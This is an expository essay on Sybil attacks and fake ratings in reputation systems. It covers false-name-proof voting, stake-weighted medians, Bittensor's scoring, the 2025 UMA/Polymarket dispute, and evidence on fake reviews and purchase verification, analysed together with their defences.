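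The tester must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to pass as one identity after another, without limit. A review site would have to simultaneously test everyone who had ever rated anything, including people who left one review two years ago. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts from the file each identity must store, but honest participants must then give up most of their disk space for as long as they stay.

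Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, then q attackers, or fewer with enough resources to pass as q, can admit any number of fakes. Even one attacker with minimal resources can get multiple identities accepted if the honest participants don't coordinate their tests, because it can present a different identity to each group of q. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, it can obtain 100 identities.

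Douceur's rule of thumb is that if each attacker can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates only a share φ/g of bad participants. For the median (φ = 1/2) and g = 10, that is 5%. The exact figure is about 9%, because the fake identities also increase the total. Ten attackers with 10 accounts each have as many accounts as 100 honest raters, and they make up 10 of the 110 participants.

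The negative conclusion depends on the practical judgement that no large system can count on equal resources and simultaneous tests. A small group with identical machines might meet both conditions. In an open system, resource tests still make each identity harder to obtain, but they don't limit how many an attacker with ample resources can have.

If an authority issues one identity per principal, different identities must belong to different principals, so the system no longer needs equal resources or simultaneous testing to tell them apart. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. For example, systems that identify participants by internet address rely on the bodies that allocate addresses, and Douceur warns that an unrelated change in how addresses work can remove the protection.

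### Copying the whole network of ratings

Many reputation systems also use the network of who rated whom. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, gives more weight to links from pages that rank highly. Fake accounts start with no reputation, so one might hope they would have little influence under such a system.

According to Traupman's summary of the theorem in Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable in principle to Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged. Scores in such a system depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which account occupies which place in it.

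The proof works by copying the network. Suppose a network has 500 participants, including a seller with the highest score and an attacker with a low one. The attacker opens 500 accounts, one for each participant, and makes them rate each other exactly as the originals do. Swapping every participant with its copy leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric system must give the top seller and that seller's copy the same score. The attacker now controls an account that ties for first place, although no honest participant has ever rated it. At a cent per identity, the attack costs $5. It fails only if the system already gives everyone the same score.

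Copying the whole network guarantees an attacker at most a tie, and it requires knowing the whole network. Real attacks can be much simpler. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) notes that under PageRank a participant can gain reputation just by adding links among its own accounts.

An operator can avoid the theorem's limit by giving up symmetry. Flow-based ratings, for example, count only reputation that reaches an account along a chain of ratings from a chosen starting participant, and no such chain leads to the copied half. But somebody has to choose that participant, and the choice is information from outside the ratings. Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture more broadly that no decentralised reputation system can cover every kind of contribution, do without trusted parties and resist Sybil attacks at once. They support this by comparing three kinds of design, but do not prove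 it.

### Voting rules that give no reason to vote twice

Perhaps an operator could let people open extra accounts but choose a rule under which they gain nothing from doing so. Researchers call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. They usually also require participation, meaning that no voter ever benefits from abstaining.

False-name-proofness and participation are very restrictive together. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows this with a short argument. Take any set of votes and add an exact copy of one of them. False-name-proofness implies that the original voter can't prefer the outcome with the copy, and participation implies that a real second voter with the same preferences can't prefer the outcome without it. Since voters in this model are never indifferent between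 two outcomes, the copy can't change the outcome.

The outcome can therefore depend on which votes appear, but not on how many people cast each one. If every star rating stands for one fixed ranking of the possible scores, then 1,000 five-star ratings and a single one-star rating must produce the same score as one of each. Most products with several hundred reviews have at least one rating at every level, so they would all get the same score.

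Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) identifies exactly which rules remain if they must also be neutral, meaning that they treat all alternatives alike. The paper allows random choices and requires that voters gain nothing from casting extra votes, even votes that differ from their first. Every remaining rule has a fixed probability of picking an alternative at random. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random and chooses the one that all voters prefer, or flips a coin if they are not unanimous. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that without randomness, no neutral rule satisfies even the weaker version in which the extra votes are exact copies. For example, if two alternatives have one vote each, swapping their names still leaves one vote for each, but neutrality would require the winner to change.

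Neutrality is a natural requirement for elections, but a star scale has an order, so a rating operator can reasonably give up neutrality. For example, the operator can set a default score of 3. If all ratings are above 3, the rule returns the lowest of them. If all are below 3, it returns the highest, and in every other case it returns 3. A seller who wants a 5 gains nothing from adding more fives, because they don't remove the lowest rating. The rule is false-name-proof for raters who want the score as close as possible to their own opinion. It also gives a score of 3 to a product with 999 five-star ratings and a single one-star rating.

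### When extra votes cost something

These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, allow each voter one free vote and charge for every additional one. Let V be what winning is worth to a voter, c the price of an extra vote, and r = c/V. With two options, their rule chooses a unanimous favourite with certainty. If both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability

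1/2 + r · (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. One more vote raises the chance of winning by at most r, which is worth at most rV = c, the price of the vote. Nobody therefore gains by buying one. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other neutral rule that meets the two requirements follows the majority more closely in any situation.

At r = 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 1 wins with probability 0.8, and one that leads by 5 to 1 is certain to win. The outcome is random only when the lead is below 1/(2r). Such close results become rare as the number of voters grows, so the probability that the rule chooses the majority's favourite approaches 1. If extra votes were free, by contrast, even a lead of 100 to 1 would end in a coin flip. A later article, *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, extends the approach to arbitrary costs.

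The number of voters this takes depends on how much winning is worth. If an extra identity costs a cent and winning is worth $10, r is 0.001 and an option with a lead of 500 votes is certain to win. If winning is worth $1,000 to some seller, certainty requires a lead of 50,000, and an option that leads by 900 to 100 wins with a probability of only 50.8%. The operator also has to know V for the voter who values winning most, or at least an upper limit on it.

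The result is even weaker if voters can share costs. If k supporters split the price c of one extra vote, each pays c/k, but all of them benefit. To remove this incentive, the rule must limit how much an extra vote raises the chance of winning to r/k. In a large electorate, the majority's advantage then depends on the ratio of votes instead of the lead. It is roughly r times the natural logarithm of that ratio. With r = 0.1 and a two-to-one majority, the majority wins only about 57% of the time, no matter how many people vote.

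Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, treat the price of an identity as a variable in games of many kinds. They point out that ordinary mechanism design in effect assumes an infinite price, while most work on false names assumes a price of zero. In their simplest example, participants share a reward R in proportion to the number of identities they present. Someone with x identities who faces y others receives

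R · x/(x + y) − cx.

With R = 10, c = 0.1 and y = 3, one identity yields 2.4 and two yield 3.8. The yield peaks at about 6.8 with 14 identities.

The fraction x/(x + y) is also the weight of x ratings in an average, so the example describes an attacker whose gain is proportional to its influence on the mean. A second identity adds R · y/((1 + y)(2 + y)) to that gain, so a price above this amount deters the attacker from buying one. With R = $10, the price must exceed $1.50 if there are three other raters, but only just under one cent if there are 1,000. This agrees with the outnumbering cost, since 1,000 identities at a cent each cost $10. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who gains nothing until it controls the median. For that attacker, a second identity may be useless even when a thousand are well worth buying, so the operator has to compare the whole gain with the cost of outnumbering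 the honest raters.

Ratings often decide who gets something scarce, such as the one featured place at the top of a page. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) study how to allocate a single good when bidders can create identities for free. They require a rule that always gives the good to someone, treats bidders alike, and charges nothing to those who place no value on the good. They also require that nobody gains by misstating how much they value the good or by adding an account. Only the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, meets all these conditions. A free lottery among sellers fails because a seller with a second account gets a second ticket. Some lotteries among high bidders also qualify if the rule only has to ensure that extra accounts bring no gain on average when everyone else is honest. The theorem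 is about allocating goods, not calculating scores, but it means a platform can't protect the featured place simply by drawing lots among its well-rated sellers.

### An apparent counterexample

Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, describe a rule that treats all identities alike, yet an attacker gains nothing by adding more, even when fakes outnumber honest participants. In their setting, a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, uses outside computers for a calculation too heavy to run on the blockchain itself. Honest computers return the true value plus a small error, such as rounding, of at most Δ in either direction.

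The program uses only the largest and smallest reports. If they differ by more than ηΔ, where η is a threshold the program publishes in advance, it rejects all the reports. Otherwise, it returns their midpoint. The threshold is at least 2 because honest reports can differ by up to 2Δ.

Suppose Δ = 1, η = 4, and the honest reports are all 10. An attacker who wants a high result can report 14, which moves the midpoint to 12. A thousand accounts that all report 14 also produce 12. Adding a report below 10 would either lower the midpoint or cause a rejection. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to control one end of the range, which takes only one account.

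The rule avoids the problem of two plausible crowds by giving no answer when they are far apart. When it accepts and at least one report is honest, the midpoint is within ηΔ/2 of that report and therefore within (η/2 + 1)Δ of the truth. This bound holds however many identities an attacker has. But an attacker can leave an item without a score by submitting a single report far from the others, whereas defeating the median takes as many accounts as there are honest raters.

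Akbari Nodehi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the adversary wants the program to accept its report, since many blockchain systems pay participants for accepted work. Their adversary values both a large error and a high chance of acceptance, and it chooses its reports after seeing the threshold. In one example, with a single honest computer and Δ = 1, the program's best threshold is η = 6.75, at which it accepts 81% of the time with a typical error of about 3.2. The strictest threshold, 2, would reduce the typical error to about 1.4, but the program would accept only 37% of the time. In another example, where the adversary gives acceptance less weight and the program gives accuracy more, the program accepts nothing.

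A saboteur doesn't satisfy the assumption. A seller who inflates its own rating wants the score to appear, so it has a reason to stay within the threshold. A rival who would be happy for the product to have no score has no such reason, and neither does someone who attacks out of spite. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the adversary places no value on acceptance.

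The rule also depends on knowing how far honest reports can differ. Rounding errors have a known limit, but honest opinions often cover the whole scale. If some honest buyers give one star and others five, any threshold below the full width of the scale rejects honest data. With a threshold wide enough to accept them, the rule accepts everything and returns 3. The method works better for ratings that report a measurement, such as how many questions a program answered correctly on a fixed test, than for ratings of taste.

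Choosing the best threshold requires knowing what the adversary wants. The program can instead learn a good threshold from how often it accepts reports over many rounds, but the proof assumes that the adversary maximises its gain in each round and never misleads the program to gain later. More honest participants don't always help. In one example, their presence changed the adversary's best strategy in a way that left the program worse off.

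The adversary's payoff in the model depends on the error and the chance of acceptance, but not on how many of its accounts are paid. If a system pays every accepted account, a thousand identical reports earn a thousand payments, so extra identities could be worth opening even though they don't change the estimate.

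## Weighting ratings by stake

Some systems weight each rating by stake, an asset that the rater has locked up and may lose. Opening more accounts costs almost nothing, but splitting a fixed sum of money among them doesn't buy any more stake. Most of these systems run on blockchains, where the stake is a tradable token that software can lock, release or destroy automatically.

### The stake-weighted median

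The stake-weighted median is the rating at which the running total of stake, counted from the lowest rating up, first reaches half of all the stake. For example, if one rater gives 1 star with a stake of 20, another gives 4 stars with 50, and a third gives 5 stars with 30, the running total is 20 after the first rating and 70 after the second. Half of all the stake is 50, so the median is 4 stars. Adding ten thousand accounts with no stake would not change it.

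Let H be the stake of the honest raters and A the stake of an adversary. The contamination fraction becomes

ε = A/(H + A),

and the guarantee keeps its form. An adversary that places all its ratings at the top moves the median from the 50th percentile of honest stake to

1/2 + A/(2H).

With H = 1,000 and A = 200, that is the 60th percentile, the same as for 200 fake ratings added to 1,000 honest ones. The adversary gains full control at A = H. The percentiles now refer to stake, not people, so an honest rater who holds 60% of the honest stake sets the median alone, regardless of how the other honest raters vote.

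### Why the weights must be linear

Suppose an account with stake s has weight f(s). If f(s) = as for some constant a, a principal who divides s among m accounts has a total weight of

as₁ + as₂ + … + asₘ = a(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) = as,

which is what it had before. No other rule has this property. If neither splitting nor merging accounts may change the total, then f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, and the only functions that satisfy this without ever becoming negative are the linear ones. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find the same for rewards. When participants share a reward in proportion to what each puts in, splitting gains nothing even if identities are free. The algebra also covers other divisible weights, such as the amount a customer has paid.

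Linear weights give rich raters much influence, and designers often try to reduce it with a concave function, under which each additional unit of stake adds less weight than the one before. The square root is a common choice. A hundred units in one account then have a weight of √100 = 10, but the same units spread over 100 accounts have a total weight of 100 · √1 = 100. Split equally among m accounts, they have a total weight of 10√m, which has no upper limit if the asset is finely divisible.

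Splitting a stake across accounts increases its total weight under every strictly concave function f that gives zero weight to zero stake. For positive stakes x and y, concavity implies that f(x) is greater than x/(x + y) times f(x + y), and that f(y) is greater than y/(x + y) times f(x + y). Adding the two gives f(x) + f(y) > f(x + y). The size of the gain depends on the function. With f(s) = ln(1 + s), 100 units carry a weight of 4.6 in one account and 69 in a hundred, and no amount of splitting takes them past 100. A cap on the stake that counts per account is weakly concave and has a similar flaw, since a holder with ten times the cap can open ten accounts and have the whole stake counted. Concave weights are safe only if something else stops a principal from holding several accounts.

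Convex weights, such as the square of the stake, reward pooling. A hundred units carry a weight of 10,000 in one account but 100 when split evenly across a hundred accounts, so splitting gains nothing. However, a large holder gets more weight than its share of the stake. An attacker with 1,000 units in one account has a weight of 1,000,000, while ten honest raters with 200 units each have a combined weight of 400,000. The attacker therefore controls the weighted median with a third of the stake.

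### What a majority of the stake costs

The outnumbering cost is now the price of acquiring as much stake as the active honest raters hold, which we call H. An attacker who buys from people who weren't rating needs to buy H. One who buys from the honest raters needs only H/2, because each unit the attacker gains is one they lose. Either purchase is likely to raise the price of stake.

Acquiring stake is not the same as spending it, though. Suppose the attacker needs $1 million of tokens for 30 days.

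- If it buys the tokens and sells them afterwards, it loses the interest it could have earned, about $5,000 at 6% a year, and whatever the price has fallen in the meantime.
- If it borrows them at the same rate, it also pays about $5,000, but the lender bears the fall in price.
- If the system destroys half the stake as a penalty, which is called slashing, the attacker loses $500,000.

A $1 million stake can thus protect a score against an attack worth up to about $5,000 or up to several hundred thousand dollars, depending on what happens to the stake afterward. Longer lock-up periods raise the first two figures.

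H also depends on who rates what. If raters choose their own items, H may be only $100 for a new product. Having every staker score every item avoids this, but then an attacker can move all the scores with a single purchase of stake.

### When the expected loss deters an attack

Stake deters an attack if the attacker expects to lose more than it gains by moving the score. Let K be the value of the stake it uses, r the cost of holding it as a share of K, δ the expected fall in the token's price, q the probability of being slashed, λ the share that slashing destroys, and G the gain. The condition is

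K(r + δ + qλ) > G.

With K = $1 million, r = 0.5%, δ = 0, q = 10% and λ = 50%, the left side is $55,000. The gain has to include every score the attacker can move while it holds the stake. A seller with 1,000 listings who gains $100 on each would gain $100,000 in total, so the attack would be profitable.

How well slashing deters false ratings depends on q, which in turn depends on who decides that a rating was false. Many systems leave this to the stake-weighted majority, so an attacker with a majority is never slashed and the honest minority is slashed instead. Slashing by majority can deter an attacker who might fall short of a majority, but an attacker who is sure to win is deterred only by the holding cost, the fall in the token's price and the risk of outside intervention.

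Designers sometimes compare the profit from an attack with the price of the tokens it requires, rather than with what the attacker would lose on those tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the aim of one stake-weighted system, UMA, as making a supermajority of tokens cost more than any profit from corruption. That is enough if the tokens become worthless after an attack, but an attacker who can resell them near the purchase price recovers most of the cost. A falling price punishes the attacker but also makes the next majority cheaper, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that this could become a spiral.

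### Wealth, absence and large holders

Wealth does not measure knowledge, and a stake-weighted score may just reflect what rich people think. Defenders of stake can reply that its purpose is to put a price on influence, and that holders who know little can delegate their stake to someone who knows more. If wealth is unrelated to opinion, weighting by it adds noise but no bias. A stake-weighted mean of independent opinions is as noisy as an equally weighted mean of 1/Σsᵢ² opinions, where sᵢ is each rater's share of the stake. If one rater holds half the stake and 500 others divide the rest equally, the mean of all 501 opinions is as noisy as an equally weighted mean of about four. If wealth is related to opinion, for example because the largest holders also sell the services they rate, adding more raters won't remove the bias.

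Honest holders may also fail to vote. If honest people own 80% of the tokens but vote with only a fifth of them, someone with just over 16% of all tokens wins. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) identifies low engagement and concentrated voting power as ways for a few holders to determine outcomes. A system can fine holders who don't vote, which raises turnout but gives the uninformed a reason to vote at random or copy others. Delegation also raises turnout and avoids this problem, but it concentrates votes among the delegates.

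Sometimes one holder already has more than half the tokens and doesn't need to buy any. The usual reply, that such a holder would suffer most from a loss of confidence in the system, is reasonable for blatant fraud. Someone with $10 million of tokens who expects a scandal to lower the price by 5% stands to lose $500,000, more than most single scores are worth. The reply is much weaker for a slight, steady bias in favour of the holder's own products, which may never affect the price.

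### Slashing without a known answer

Slashing the stake behind a false report is simple when the truth comes out later. A rating such as "helpful" or "four stars" can't be checked this way, so systems usually compare each vote with the majority. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the blockchain voting systems Kleros and UMA are both designed on the assumption that voters who want to maximise their reward should ask what most other voters are likely to decide. This leads to honest votes if everyone expects everyone else to be honest, but it can also lead everyone to vote for an answer they privately think is wrong.

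Slashing everyone far from the median also punishes honest disagreement. If raters with 60% of the honest stake think a service deserves 4 stars and the rest think it deserves 2, those who report 2 are slashed for accurately reporting their opinion, and they will learn to report 4 or leave.

One remedy is a small penalty. With a 50% penalty, a rater who honestly disagrees with the majority on one vote in ten would lose about three quarters of its stake over 20 votes. With a 0.1% penalty it would lose only 0.2%, but an attacker who staked $1 million and failed would lose only $1,000. The other remedy is to slash only where there is a check outside the vote, such as testing the rated program on questions with known solutions. This works well, but only for the part of quality that such questions measure, and someone trustworthy has to supply the solutions.

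### Bittensor

Bittensor is a network that pays people for providing AI services and uses stake-weighted scores to set the payments. Its token is TAO. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to one task, such as generating images, and open to at most 256 participants. Miners perform the task and validators score them. Miners as a group receive 41% of a subnet's newly issued tokens, validators as a group another 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

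In Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, each validator i, with a share Sᵢ of the stake, gives each miner j a weight Wᵢⱼ. The miner's ceiling is the highest weight that validators with at least a share κ of the stake met or exceeded, and the system clips any higher weight to this ceiling. With κ = 0.5, the default, the ceiling is the stake-weighted median. The miner's rank is the stake-weighted sum of its clipped weights, and its payment is proportional to its rank.

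Suppose validators with 60% of the stake give a miner a weight of 0.10, and a colluding 40% give it 0.90. Without clipping, the miner's rank would be 0.42. The ceiling is 0.10, so clipping reduces the rank to 0.10 and the colluders gain nothing. However, clipping doesn't raise low weights. If the colluding 40% give an honest miner zero, the ceiling stays at 0.10, but the rank falls to 0.6 · 0.10 = 0.06. A minority therefore can't raise its friends' scores by overrating them, but it can still lower its rivals' scores in proportion to its stake, as it could with an ordinary mean.

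Bittensor calls its penalty for validators who exceed the ceiling "slashing", but the penalty cuts their bonds, which determine their share of future rewards, and leaves their staked tokens alone. An attacker therefore recovers its locked capital and loses only income. Rewarding agreement has also encouraged free-riding. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, describes validators who copy the public weights instead of evaluating miners. It proposes concealing the weights for a time before revealing them.

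Because Bittensor pays rewards in tokens that can become stake, ε can grow from round to round. The developers simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, in which honest validators held 60% of the stake. To keep that share, the honest side had to produce 60% of the useful work when validators on the same side agreed exactly, 67% when their weights varied by 20% of the average, and 73% when they varied by 40%. Bittensor therefore acknowledges that when scoring is highly subjective, a coalition with 40% of the stake can gain a majority over time if it does at least 30% of the useful work. The median's threshold of one half holds within each round, but it doesn't keep the honest side above one half in later rounds.

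*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how stake was distributed in all 64 subnets then active, using daily records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of the wallets together held a majority.

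These percentages somewhat overstate the concentration, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. The sum of validators' squared shares was 0.06 in the median subnet, so a stake-weighted mean of their ratings would be about as noisy as a simple mean of 17 ratings. Lui and Sun leave delegation for later work, but a large validator may depend on many small holders who could withdraw their support. On the other hand, one principal may control several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher.

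They also found that stake predicted rewards much better than performance did. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.5 to 0.8 in most subnets, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for performance and reward. They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, this is partly by design. For miners, the conclusion is less certain, because the reward formula doesn't use a miner's own stake, and miners who earn more may accumulate more tokens.

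Lui and Sun propose capping stake at the 88th percentile to make a majority harder to assemble. In their data, the cap raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But this calculation assumes that the wallets stay the same, and the cap would give every large holder a reason to split its stake among several. The limit on the number of validators would restrict splitting to some extent. According to Bittensor's *max validators*, by default only the 128 accounts with the most stake weight in a subnet count as validators, so each part of a split stake would have to rank among them.

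These measurements end on 12 February 2025, the day before an upgrade changed how Bittensor values subnets. Bittensor now computes a validator's weight in a subnet by adding its holdings of the subnet's own token, called alpha, to 0.18 times its TAO. Accounts below a threshold of about 1,000 TAO-equivalent don't count, so small holders can gain influence by pooling. Ten holders with 500 each have no influence separately, but they have a weight of 5,000 if they pool.

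Separate tokens also let an attacker concentrate on one subnet. In March 2026, all TAO was worth $3.4 billion, but the 128 subnets' alpha tokens totaled about $1.4 billion, an average of $11 million per subnet. The cost of a majority in one subnet also depends on how much TAO counts there and how far buying moves the price, but it is probably a small fraction of the network's value. FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, written after April 2026, estimates that holders had staked only about 20% of circulating TAO to subnets. xTAO (2026), a company that runs a validator, announced that another upgrade doubled the number of available subnets to 256 in May 2026. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a newer version of Yuma Consensus that changes how bonds work, while Bittensor's *kappa* still documents the stake-weighted median with a default of one half.

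The scoring rule also depends on people whose power doesn't come from stake-weighted voting. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* reports that the Rao Foundation runs the computers that produce the blockchain, and that only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade it. The project's co-founder aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that Covenant AI, which ran several leading subnets, left in April 2026. Its representative called the arrangement "decentralization theatre".

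### The disputed UMA vote of March 2025

UMA uses stake to settle questions of fact. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. When an event is over, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands unless somebody disputes it in time. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. If a dispute reaches a vote, UMA token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Votes are weighted by stake, and holders who voted incorrectly lose part of theirs.

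In March 2025, one Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. In *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, Malwa (2025) reported that the price of "yes" implied a probability of 9% on 24 March and 100% a day later, although the two countries had reached no official agreement. Proposing an outcome required a bond of $750, while people had bet $7 million on the question. The question resolved as "yes". Polymarket conceded that this was too soon, but it stood by the voting process and refused refunds.

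Suspicion fell on a holder known as BornTooLate.eth. According to a CoinDesk report reposted by Cryptonewz (2025), this holder had one of the five largest stakes, about 1.3 million UMA tokens, and had voted "yes". UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack, and CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* noted that nobody appeared to have made much money.

A stake of 1.3 million tokens was probably too small to decide the vote alone. CryptoRank, a news aggregator, put the total stake in a later disputed vote at 23 million tokens, of which 1.3 million would have been under 6%. The same principal may have controlled other addresses, or other large holders may have agreed with it. Later in 2025, *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. It also suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders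 visibly back a wrong outcome early. A smaller voter who expects the large holders to win also expects to lose stake by disagreeing with them, so a large holder can influence more votes than it owns.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the vote was manipulation or a mistake. Either way, the outcome stood even though Polymarket considered it premature, and anyone who had voted "no" incurred the penalty for incorrect voting.

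The later figures allow a rough estimate of what an attack would cost an outsider. CryptoRank valued the 23 million tokens at $25 million. If all their holders voted honestly, an attacker would need 0.65/0.35 times as many tokens, about 43 million, to pass a decision with 65% of the votes. Those would cost $46 million before the purchases raised the price. But the attacker could resell them. Holding them may also bring in money, since CryptoRank reports that slashing takes only a small part of the stake and that staked tokens earn 21% a year. A coalition of existing large holders wouldn't have to buy anything.

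Disputes of this kind continued that summer, when token holders had to settle a $242 million market on whether President Zelenskyy had worn a suit (The Defiant, *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*). Polymarket has since begun using a version of UMA's system that can restrict who may propose an outcome. This may prevent careless or dishonest proposals, but Nechepurenko notes that disputes still go to the token vote, and *Whether Is Not When* (2026) confirms this for the current system. *SoK* adds that an administrator's account could overrule a defective vote. This might stop a majority attack, but only by relying on a trusted party instead of the stake.

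## Tying ratings to transactions

Under transaction anchoring, a rating system counts a rating only if it comes with a recorded payment or a completed task. An attacker can't recover money spent in another person's shop, whereas someone who buys tokens to win a vote can sell them afterwards. The rule therefore looks much stronger than a check on new accounts. If an item costs $20 and 1,000 customers have rated it, an attacker appears to need $20,000 to match them.

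### Buying from oneself

A rival who wants to lower the score really does have to pay that much, and the money goes to the seller it is attacking. A seller who wants to raise its own score can open buyer accounts and shop with itself. This is self-dealing. The price moves from one of the seller's accounts to another, and the seller loses only what the platform takes. With a price v, a fixed fee f, and a commission that takes a share t of the price, each fake rating costs the seller

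f + tv.

If a seller buys their own $20 item to rate it, the rating costs them $3 on a site with a 15% commission and no fixed fee, provided they don't ship anything. On a blockchain with a 2-cent fee and no commission, it costs 2 cents, so matching the ratings of 1,000 honest customers costs $20.

The seller also chooses v. Between June and December 2005, 526 sellers on eBay posted 6,526 listings for nearly worthless items that seemed to exist only to generate feedback. More than 80% of the listings offered immediate purchase for one penny. With 30 cents in fees, each sale lost the seller 29 cents, so 1,000 positive ratings would have cost $290. *On bidder zones, cell phones and ballot stuffing* describes the same practice among colluding buyers and sellers. It is usually called ballot stuffing, and false ratings that lower someone else's score are called bad-mouthing.

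Weighting each rating by the amount paid stops penny sales from counting as much as larger ones, but it doesn't stop self-dealing. A seller can send the same $100 back and forth between two accounts a thousand times and record $100,000 in sales. At two transfers per round and 2 cents per transfer, this costs $40. A commission works better because it grows with the recorded amount. At 15%, recording the same $100,000 would cost $15,000.

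### Fees that make ballot stuffing unprofitable

A high enough fee makes fake sales unprofitable. Bhattacharjee and Goel derived a condition for this that relates the cost of a transaction to the reputation premium, which is the extra money a seller earns because of a better rating. In the simplest case, one more positive rating raises the seller's profit by Δ on each of its next N sales, and a fake sale costs F. Ballot stuffing doesn't pay if

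F > NΔ.

If a rating adds one cent to the profit on each of the next 500 sales, the transaction fee has to exceed $5 to make faking that rating unprofitable. Honest sellers pay the same fee on every real sale, which is more than a quarter of the price of a $20 item. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, says it is unclear whether fees high enough to prevent fake feedback would be low enough to keep legitimate users.

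A single fee is also unlikely to suit every seller, because early ratings change a seller's score far more than later ones. Suppose the score is the mean of all ratings and is currently 3.5. A fake five raises it by 0.3 for a new seller with four ratings, but by only 0.0015 for an established seller with 999. If profit rises in proportion to the score, the fee needed to deter fake ratings is 200 times as high for the new seller.

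*On bidder zones, cell phones and ballot stuffing* points out that the condition assumes the seller bears the cost. In self-dealing, the same party is both buyer and seller, so it doesn't matter which side the platform charges.

### What purchase verification prevents in practice

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared hotel reviews on Expedia, which accepted them only from people who had booked through the site, with those on TripAdvisor, which accepted them from anyone. The two sites may attract different guests, so a difference in their scores would not by itself reveal fakes. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap between the sites was larger where someone had more reason to cheat. They expected the strongest motive among independent hotels whose owners had only one property, since a chain caught faking reviews would damage all its hotels.

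The results fit this prediction. Independent hotels with small owners had more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than chain hotels did. Hotels next door to them also had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia. The estimates imply about seven extra fake positive reviews for such an independent hotel and six extra fake negative ones for its neighbour, when the average hotel had about 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. Requiring a booking therefore seems to prevent much of the manipulation. The comparison can't rule out fake reviews on Expedia, because a hotel that faked equally on both sites would show no gap.

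Purchase verification on Amazon has not stopped sellers from buying fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product on Amazon at the normal price and posted a five-star review. The seller then refunded the money outside Amazon, sometimes with a small reward. Ratings, review counts and sales rose while the recruiting lasted. After it stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products, which suggests that most of the sellers were promoting poor products. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days.

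These purchases work economically like self-dealing, even though each reviewer is a separate person. The seller refunds the buyer where the platform can't see it, and bears only the cost of the product, the commission and the reward. For a $20 item that costs $5 to make and ship, with a 15% commission and a $2 reward, a five-star review costs $10. That is a thousand times the price of a one-cent identity, and 1,000 reviews would cost $10,000. But it is only half the $20 that a review appears to cost, and verifying that every reviewer is a different person would not raise it.

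### Starting from one's own payments

Self-dealing works because an outside observer can't tell which payments stay within one principal's accounts. A buyer, however, can be sure of its own payments. Suppose it has bought from seller P for months, and another account has paid both P and an unfamiliar seller Q. The shared seller is some evidence that the other account's choices are relevant to the buyer, which is a reason to consider Q. To fake this connection, Q's owner would have to pay P from one of its own accounts, and P would keep the money. A rating based on such connections depends on which buyer is asking, so the copying attack in Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to it.

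When many such chains connect a buyer to a seller, the system needs to add them up without counting the same evidence more than once. The usual method is maximum flow. Each link has a capacity, such as the amount one party has paid another, and the maximum flow is the most that can pass from the buyer to the seller without exceeding the capacity of any link. A cut is a set of links whose removal disconnects the buyer from the seller. By a classic theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut.

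*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) illustrates why this limits Sybil identities. Two honest agents, A and C, each have one link of capacity 10 to an adversary, B. B creates four more identities and connects them with links of capacity 1,000. Anything that flows from the honest agents to these identities must still cross the two original links, so the total can't exceed 20, however many identities B adds behind them.

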